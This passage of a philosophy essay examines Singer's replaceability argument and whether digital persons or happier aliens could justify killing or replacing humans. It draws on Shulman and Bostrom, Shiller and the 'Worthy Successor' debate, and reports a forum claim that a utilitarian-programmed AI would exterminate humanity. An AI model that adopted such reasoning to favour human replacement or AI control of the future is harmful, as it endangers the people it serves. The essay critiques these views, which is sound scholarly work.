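A stronger obstacle might come from what Chappell writes about possible people. If the killer spares Ada, Ben never exists, so no one could regret it for his sake. We might be sorry that the world lacks another happy person, but that is a different, less personal concern. One could argue that such concerns should never outweigh what we owe to someone who exists. Chappell leaves open whether we should even prefer benefiting actual people to creating happier new ones, and says that utilitarians who think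 we should can adjust their theory of value to fit.

### McMahan's repair of Singer's theory

McMahan ends his article with the repair that a utilitarian could accept. It drops the debit view and treats satisfying a preference as a good only if the preference doesn't depend on our choice. It applies the prior-existence view to preferences and the total view to happiness, and gives preferences priority. Each view fails on its own, but the combination leaves out Ben's satisfied preferences and still implies that it is wrong to conceive the miserable child.

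*Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* describes how Singer himself earlier combined the two views. He applied them to different kinds of beings instead of different kinds of value, and reserved the prior-existence view for persons. This had the odd result that no number of happy people could replace Ada, but enough happy sheep could. McMahan's repair at least counts the happiness of people and sheep in the same way.

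One drawback of the repair is that it doesn't treat Parfit's two women equally. The first woman's child will exist and want to be healthy whether or not her mother takes the pill, so refusing the pill thwarts a preference that counts. The second woman's child has wishes that depend on her mother's choice, so only lost happiness counts against refusing to wait. The repair therefore implies that the first woman does the greater wrong, although Parfit and Singer judged the two equally wrong. McMahan raises a similar difficulty for Singer's original mixed view. People who already think it worse to harm a particular child than to have a less fortunate one may not mind this result.

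The repaired theory also protects people according to what they want now. The contented monk wants almost nothing, so only his happiness protects him, and one slightly happier successor can outweigh that. McMahan's own account of interests protects the monk much better. McMahan describes the two views as similar, and they are for Ada, because she wants a great deal from her future. But enough successors can outweigh her on either view. To rule that out, Singer would have to add a constraint against killing that no number of new lives could override, and his theory would then no longer be utilitarian.

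## Replacing humans with digital persons

So far Ada has been safer in practice than in principle, because hardly any killer could know that her death would bring one happier person into existence, let alone sixteen. Computers might remove that uncertainty. A *digital person* would be a self-conscious being that has preferences and runs on a computer. Engineers could copy one in moments and choose what it wants and how happy it is.

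### What engineers could choose

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, call a being a *super-beneficiary* if it gets far more well-being than a human can from the same resources. The simplest way for digital minds to do this is by being produced in large numbers. It takes nine months to produce a human baby, but anyone with the hardware could delete a digital mind and immediately run a fully developed copy of the newest edition. Digital minds might also need little energy. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, Shulman and Bostrom write, we would have a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds whenever energy is scarce.

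Digital persons might also be much happier than we are. An animal can lose all its future offspring in a few moments in a fire, while no single meal can gain it nearly as much. Natural selection may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. Engineers wouldn't have to copy that imbalance, or the boredom that dulls our pleasures.

Engineers could design digital persons with preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, which is the most important point for Singer's debit view. Shulman and Bostrom's examples are the preferences that at least fourteen stars exist and that somebody press a certain red button at least once.

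People disagree about whether any AI system in use in 2026 has preferences that count morally. If a preference is just whatever best explains goal-directed behaviour, as some philosophers think, a computer can easily have one. The question is much harder if only a being that feels can have preferences that count. Singer agreed in 2023 that the language models of the time were not sentient. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes even those who want AI to succeed humanity as basing their case on what AIs could become.

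### Fourteen stars

On the credit account, killing Ada lowers the score by 220. Her death might free enough electricity to run 23 digital persons, each with a preference of weight 10 that there be at least fourteen stars. They would add 230 as soon as they existed, because that preference is already satisfied. Replacing Ada would therefore raise the total, even if the digital persons never did anything. *Upgrading moral theories to include complex values*, an essay from an online forum, concludes more generally that an AI programmed with conventional utilitarianism would exterminate us and create beings whose preferences are easier to satisfy.

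A defender of the credit account could refuse to count silly preferences, as some philosophers already do with a man's obsessive wish to count the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. Shulman and Bostrom reply that digital persons could want love, knowledge and achievement, as we do, and could get close equivalents in virtual reality. Excluding preferences like the one about the fourteen stars would therefore make satisfied digital persons only slightly harder to create.

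Creating a single digital person with enormously strong preferences would be more difficult. We can infer from a being's choices how strong each of its preferences is compared with its others, but not compared with Ada's. If an engineer multiplied the strength of all its preferences by a thousand, the being would behave the same way. Some theories deal with this by giving each being's preferences the same total weight, but then, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, a digital thermostat might count for as much as a person. Equal weighting also wouldn't prevent a large number of digital persons from outweighing Ada.

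### A perfect life still scores zero

The debit view works much better for the fourteen stars. The 23 digital persons add nothing to the score, so killing Ada to make room for them scores minus 100, compared with minus 15 if she lives. Designing people to be satisfied resembles Parfit's offer of an addiction with a lifetime supply of the drug. Singer's refusal to give credit for satisfied cravings seems more reasonable here than it did with ordinary people such as Ben.

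The debit view gives us no reason against creating these digital persons if nobody has to die. Ben's life scores minus 10 because he leaves some preferences unsatisfied, but an engineer could make sure that a digital person leaves none. If digital persons also helped existing people get what they want, the debit view would give us a reason to create them.

But the debit view would also favour an empty world over a human one. Suppose everyone alive now is like Ada, and that each later generation is as large as ours and consists of people like Ben. Killing everyone today adds a debit of 85 per person. If humanity continues instead, each later generation adds 10 per person, so the debit reaches 90 after nine generations and exceeds the debit from killing everyone now. On these figures, the debit view implies that anyone who expects humanity to last another three centuries should want to end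 it now. The total debit is the same whether perfectly satisfied digital persons then replace us or nobody does.

Knutsson (2019) discusses a similar objection to negative utilitarianism, the theory that we should only minimise suffering. In one version, negative utilitarians have to approve of painlessly killing everyone in a paradise that would otherwise contain some mild, brief suffering. The debit view justifies the killing less readily because it counts the inhabitants' wish to live, but it still does so if the paradise would last long enough and its later inhabitants would sometimes be disappointed.

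Adding happiness to the ledger solves that problem but leaves Ada open to replacement again. Suppose the energy that would sustain her for her remaining forty years could instead provide 4,800 years of digital life, at the rate Shulman and Bostrom imagine. If each of those years contains one unit of happiness and no preference goes unsatisfied, it is better to kill Ada as long as a unit is worth more than about 0.018 points. The threshold was 2.375 points when Ben was her only possible successor.

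Singer could still protect Ada by giving preferences lexical priority over happiness. McMahan objected that this would make it wrong to create almost anyone, but an engineer could create digital persons who are happy and have no disappointments. Lexical priority would then allow a flourishing digital future but forbid killing Ada to bring it about. Having human children would still be wrong, however, so Singer would escape McMahan's dilemma only if all new persons were digital.

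### Happier aliens

A hedonist has to accept replacement openly, since 4,800 units of happiness are better than 40. The economist Tyler Cowen put a similar case to Singer on the podcast Conversations with Tyler (2023). In this case, which Cowen borrowed from Bernard Williams, aliens are coming who may do away with us, and they could be happier on Earth than we are. Cowen doubted that any utilitarian would sign up to fight on the aliens' side, and Singer answered, "Okay, you've just met one."

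For Singer to side with the aliens, they would have to be wiser than we are, know how to make the world better for everyone, and give our interests full weight, instead of discounting them as we discount the interests of animals. If they still concluded that we had to go, and their calculations were right, he would be on their side. Cowen replied that the aliens might not be wise, only happier, with less stress and depression, and that he would still side with the humans. "I would not," said Singer. He thought that if the aliens' victory would produce more happiness overall, their interest happened to coincide with the universal good. He rejected Williams's question about whose side he was on, on the grounds that humanity is not a football team.

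So Singer's only real condition was that total happiness be higher. He said he wouldn't know what to do if there were no common measure of happiness. That problem matters more for digital persons than for aliens whom Cowen had simply declared to be happier. A program could report bliss and feel nothing, and a hedonist would consider replacing humanity with such programs a complete loss. *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, *The Trajectory*'s podcast interview with the astronomer Martin Rees, makes consciousness the condition in its title.

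Cowen's aliens also already exist. If they need the Earth, even someone who rejects replacement has to weigh their interests against ours, as a doctor weighs one patient's interests against another's. Siding with them therefore doesn't commit anyone to killing people to create happier ones. The total view, towards which Singer leans, does commit him to that, at least in principle.

Later in the interview, Cowen asked whether human extinction would be less of a tragedy if there were intelligent aliens too far away to ever reach us. Singer said the same amount of happiness would be lost either way. His answer fits the rule that a good can make up for a harm only if both result from the same act. The aliens would be happy whether or not we died out, whereas digital successors might exist only because we had.

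Singer was a guest on The Trajectory's *Optimizing the Future for Joy, and the Exploration of the Good* (2025), an episode in a podcast series about which posthuman intelligences would deserve to steer the future. On a hedonist view such as Singer's, an AI that felt nothing could deserve to steer the future by making others happy, but it could not replace us as beings whose lives are good.

Knutsson thinks hedonists who count happiness have no grounds to look down on negative utilitarians. The hedonists' own theory approves of killing everyone in a paradise without suffering if sentient machines with slightly higher total well-being would replace them. He argues that killing to prevent something terrible is one of the least objectionable kinds of killing, whereas adding happiness to a world doesn't seem enough to justify killing.

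Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get the rest. On the total view, this is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it more than 90 per cent as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world so much richer. The bargain is attractive, but strict hedonists would need some further reason to honour it, because if the world's resources could support a trillion happy digital persons, the human share would prevent a hundred million of them from existing. Shulman and Bostrom offer such reasons, including the chance that our moral theory is wrong and the need to avoid conflict.

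### Dying out instead

The arguments so far have concerned killing, but humanity could also end without anyone being killed. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that once we can design artificial creatures that live much better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should arrange our own extinction to make room for them. He rules out force and suicide. Instead, each generation could have fewer children than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial progeny for company.

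Shiller starts from climate change. Most people think it wrong to improve our own lives slightly if doing so lowers future generations' quality of life far more, even though our choice affects who those generations will be. He infers that we should also accept a comparatively small sacrifice to make future lives much better. The two principles are hard to tell apart, because when our choice determines who will exist, it makes no particular future person better or worse off, and we can compare only how well the possible people would live.

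He compares the choice with Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one they expect will have the best life. Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, notes that this principle applies only to people who are going to have children anyway, and that if we extend it to humanity as a whole, it is unclear who has the duty. Humanity as a whole has never made a decision like a couple's choice of which child to have.

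Dying out avoids the objection to replacing Ada, because she lives as long as she otherwise would have and nothing thwarts her wish to go on living. The debit view even supports Shiller. A human child like Ben would add a debit of 10, while a well-designed digital child would add none. On the debit view, then, Ada should have a digital child instead of a human one, although it would be wrong to kill her and replace her with a digital person. Singer used the same reasoning to explain why Parfit's second woman should wait and conceive a healthier child.

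On the debit view, replacing humans with digital persons can be objectionable only because of what living people want. Many people want grandchildren, and many want humanity to have a future. Shiller says he can find no weighty justification for wanting there always to be human beings, but a preference utilitarian counts preferences without requiring a justification. Ada's wish to see the library reopen could go on the ledger without one, and so can a wish that people will still be reading there in a thousand years.

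How far this helps depends on what people want. Suppose each of eight billion people has a preference of weight 12 for humanity to continue. If humanity dies out, these frustrated preferences add 12 per person to the debit. Keeping the population at eight billion adds 10 per person each generation, so after two generations the debit from continuing is larger. Later generations may also want humanity to continue, but that only increases the number of people whose preference will be frustrated when humanity ends.

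The calculation changes if we keep only a token number of humans for the sake of diversity, as Shiller allows we might. A community of 10,000 people like Ben would add a debit of only 100,000 per generation. If its survival were enough to satisfy wishes with a total weight of 96 billion, the community would be worth keeping for 960,000 generations. But most people who hope that humanity has a future probably want more than the survival of such a small community.

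Some people might be content with digital heirs. A digital person could satisfy a scientist who wants somebody to finish working out the laws of physics, just as Ben could satisfy Ada's wish by reopening the library. But a digital person couldn't give a man the human grandchildren he wants. People might also change their minds. If good arguments persuaded everyone to welcome digital heirs, their old wishes would no longer count as debits, just as the boy's wish to drive trains no longer did, but persuading them with propaganda wouldn't cancel those debits.

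### Fifty wishes for one death

Shulman and Bostrom ask separately whether we should create super-beneficiaries and how we should treat them once they exist. If we use the ledger to answer both questions, the combined result can be very bad for Ada.

Suppose somebody could create fifty digital persons, each with a preference of weight 3 that will be satisfied only if Ada dies. They could have this preference without being cruel, for example because they want the electricity that her life-support machine uses.

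| | Debit view | Credit account |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody creates them, and Ada lives | −15 | 120 |
| Somebody creates them, and Ada lives | −15 − 150 = −165 | 120 − 150 = −30 |
| Somebody creates them and kills Ada | −100 | 150 − 100 = 50 |

On the debit view, it is wrong to create the fifty, because whether we then kill Ada or spare her, the outcome is worse than minus 15, the score for not creating them. Once they exist, minus 15 is no longer available, and killing Ada scores better than sparing her. Even 29 would have been enough. The view is consistent, since it ranks the three outcomes in the same order before and after the fifty are created. But Ada was safe before they existed, and the view now implies that we should kill her, although she has done nothing in the meantime.

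The credit account gives the same two answers, but with 74 such persons it would also recommend creating them in order to kill Ada. The debit view never recommends that, however many there are. But if an enemy of hers had already created the fifty, killing her would be right on the debit view, even though creating them was wrong.

Deleting the fifty wouldn't help, because their debits would outlast them, just as Ada's would outlast her. An engineer couldn't cancel the debits by editing the fifty's wishes either, for the same reason that Ada shouldn't take the pill that would replace her wishes.

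Singer could say that a sensible public rule would ignore preferences that people manufacture to get their way. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a similar rule for elections. If we could copy ourselves, anyone who made copies might have to share a single vote with them, so that the richest candidate couldn't win by making the most voters. Ignoring manufactured preferences is a good rule to announce in advance, because it discourages people from creating the fifty. Once the fifty exist, the rule is harder to defend at the critical level, because they are people with wishes of their own who didn't ask to be used for someone else's ends.

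McMahan's repair of Singer's theory does worse at the first step. It ignores preferences that depend on our choice, so a creator who intends to spare Ada can leave the wishes of the fifty out of the calculation. Once the fifty exist, their wishes count in full. Ada's present preferences score 80 if she lives, but the wishes of the fifty lower this to minus 70, while killing her scores 50.

A constraint against killing would block the second step. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that humans could lose a great deal even if nobody violated it, because digital minds might have stronger claims to public money. If a government paid everyone an equal basic income and digital persons multiplied quickly, the payment would fall below what a human needs to survive. If it gave the money to whoever would benefit most, it would fund a year of life for a digital person rather than a day for a human.

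Engineers could just as easily design preferences that protect Ada. If each of the fifty wanted her to live, with a weight of 3, sparing her would score minus 15 and killing her minus 250. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold arrangements under which humans also do well. They acknowledge a worry about engineering people to consent, which many of us would find sinister if done to children. They reply that the makers of a digital mind have to give it some preferences, so there may be no natural default to leave alone. That seems right, but then on any theory that adds up preferences, Ada's safety would depend on whoever designs the digital minds' preferences.

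### Who wants a successor

Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox report, attended an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 on creating a "Worthy Successor" to humanity. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI also attended. Its organiser, Daniel Faggella, who hosts the podcast on which Singer appeared, compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness. He asked, if AI could carry the flame much further, shouldn't we let it? The comparison has the same weakness as Regan's cup, because Ada's consciousness doesn't pass to anyone when she dies.

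One AI researcher at the event told Samuel that it would be all right if humans didn't survive, because AIs learn from human text and so the human spirit would live on. Perhaps it would, in the way Shakespeare's has, and that might satisfy an author who cares only about her books. But it wouldn't satisfy anyone who wants to stay alive.

Samuel's own objection is that value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to ourselves. This works well against Faggella's flame, which seems to matter apart from anyone who enjoys it, but less well against Shulman and Bostrom, because a digital person's happiness would be valuable to that person. To reject replacement on this ground, Samuel would also have to claim, as defenders of the prior-existence view do, that nobody loses anything if the digital person never exists.

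Some people in this debate want to change who is in charge, not to replace humans. Faggella's stated aim, according to a news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, is an intelligence that we would gladly see "determine the future path of life itself". Humans could live long and happily under such a ruler. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an AI developer who expects this outcome. He doesn't want it, but he prefers it to his greatest fear, that everyone might die.

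The philosopher Émile Torres thinks the label "AI successionism" hides how common the wish to replace our species is. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that many in Silicon Valley reject purely artificial successors but want to become posthuman themselves, for instance by uploading their minds to computers. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres 2025) gives the investor Peter Thiel as an example. Asked whether the human race should survive, Thiel hesitated at length before saying yes, then explained that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies.

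Torres treats both hopes as forms of wanting humanity to end, but the difference between them is crucial to Singer's question. If Ada survives as an upload, nobody has replaced her. If the upload is only a very good copy, scanning and destroying her brain kills her, and the copy is in the position of Bernstein's clone, even if it believes it is Ada.

Advocates of AI successors often accuse their opponents of prejudice. According to Vox, the Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a speciesist in 2015 for not wanting digital minds to take over. The charge is fair against anyone who thinks a digital person's happiness matters less because the person runs on silicon. But Ada can agree that digital persons matter as much as she does and still object to being killed to make room for one, just as strongly as she would if her successor were human.

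Equal status also protects digital persons. Shulman and Bostrom think companies might routinely erase obsolete minds and run more profitable ones on the same hardware. If Singer was right that a new person's satisfied preferences can't make up for a thwarted wish to live, then deleting a digital person who wants to go on living is as hard to justify as killing Ada, however much better the next version may be. A company could avoid the problem by designing digital persons without that wish. On a theory that counts only preferences, it could then replace them whenever it liked, but many people will think it had already wronged them by designing them that way.
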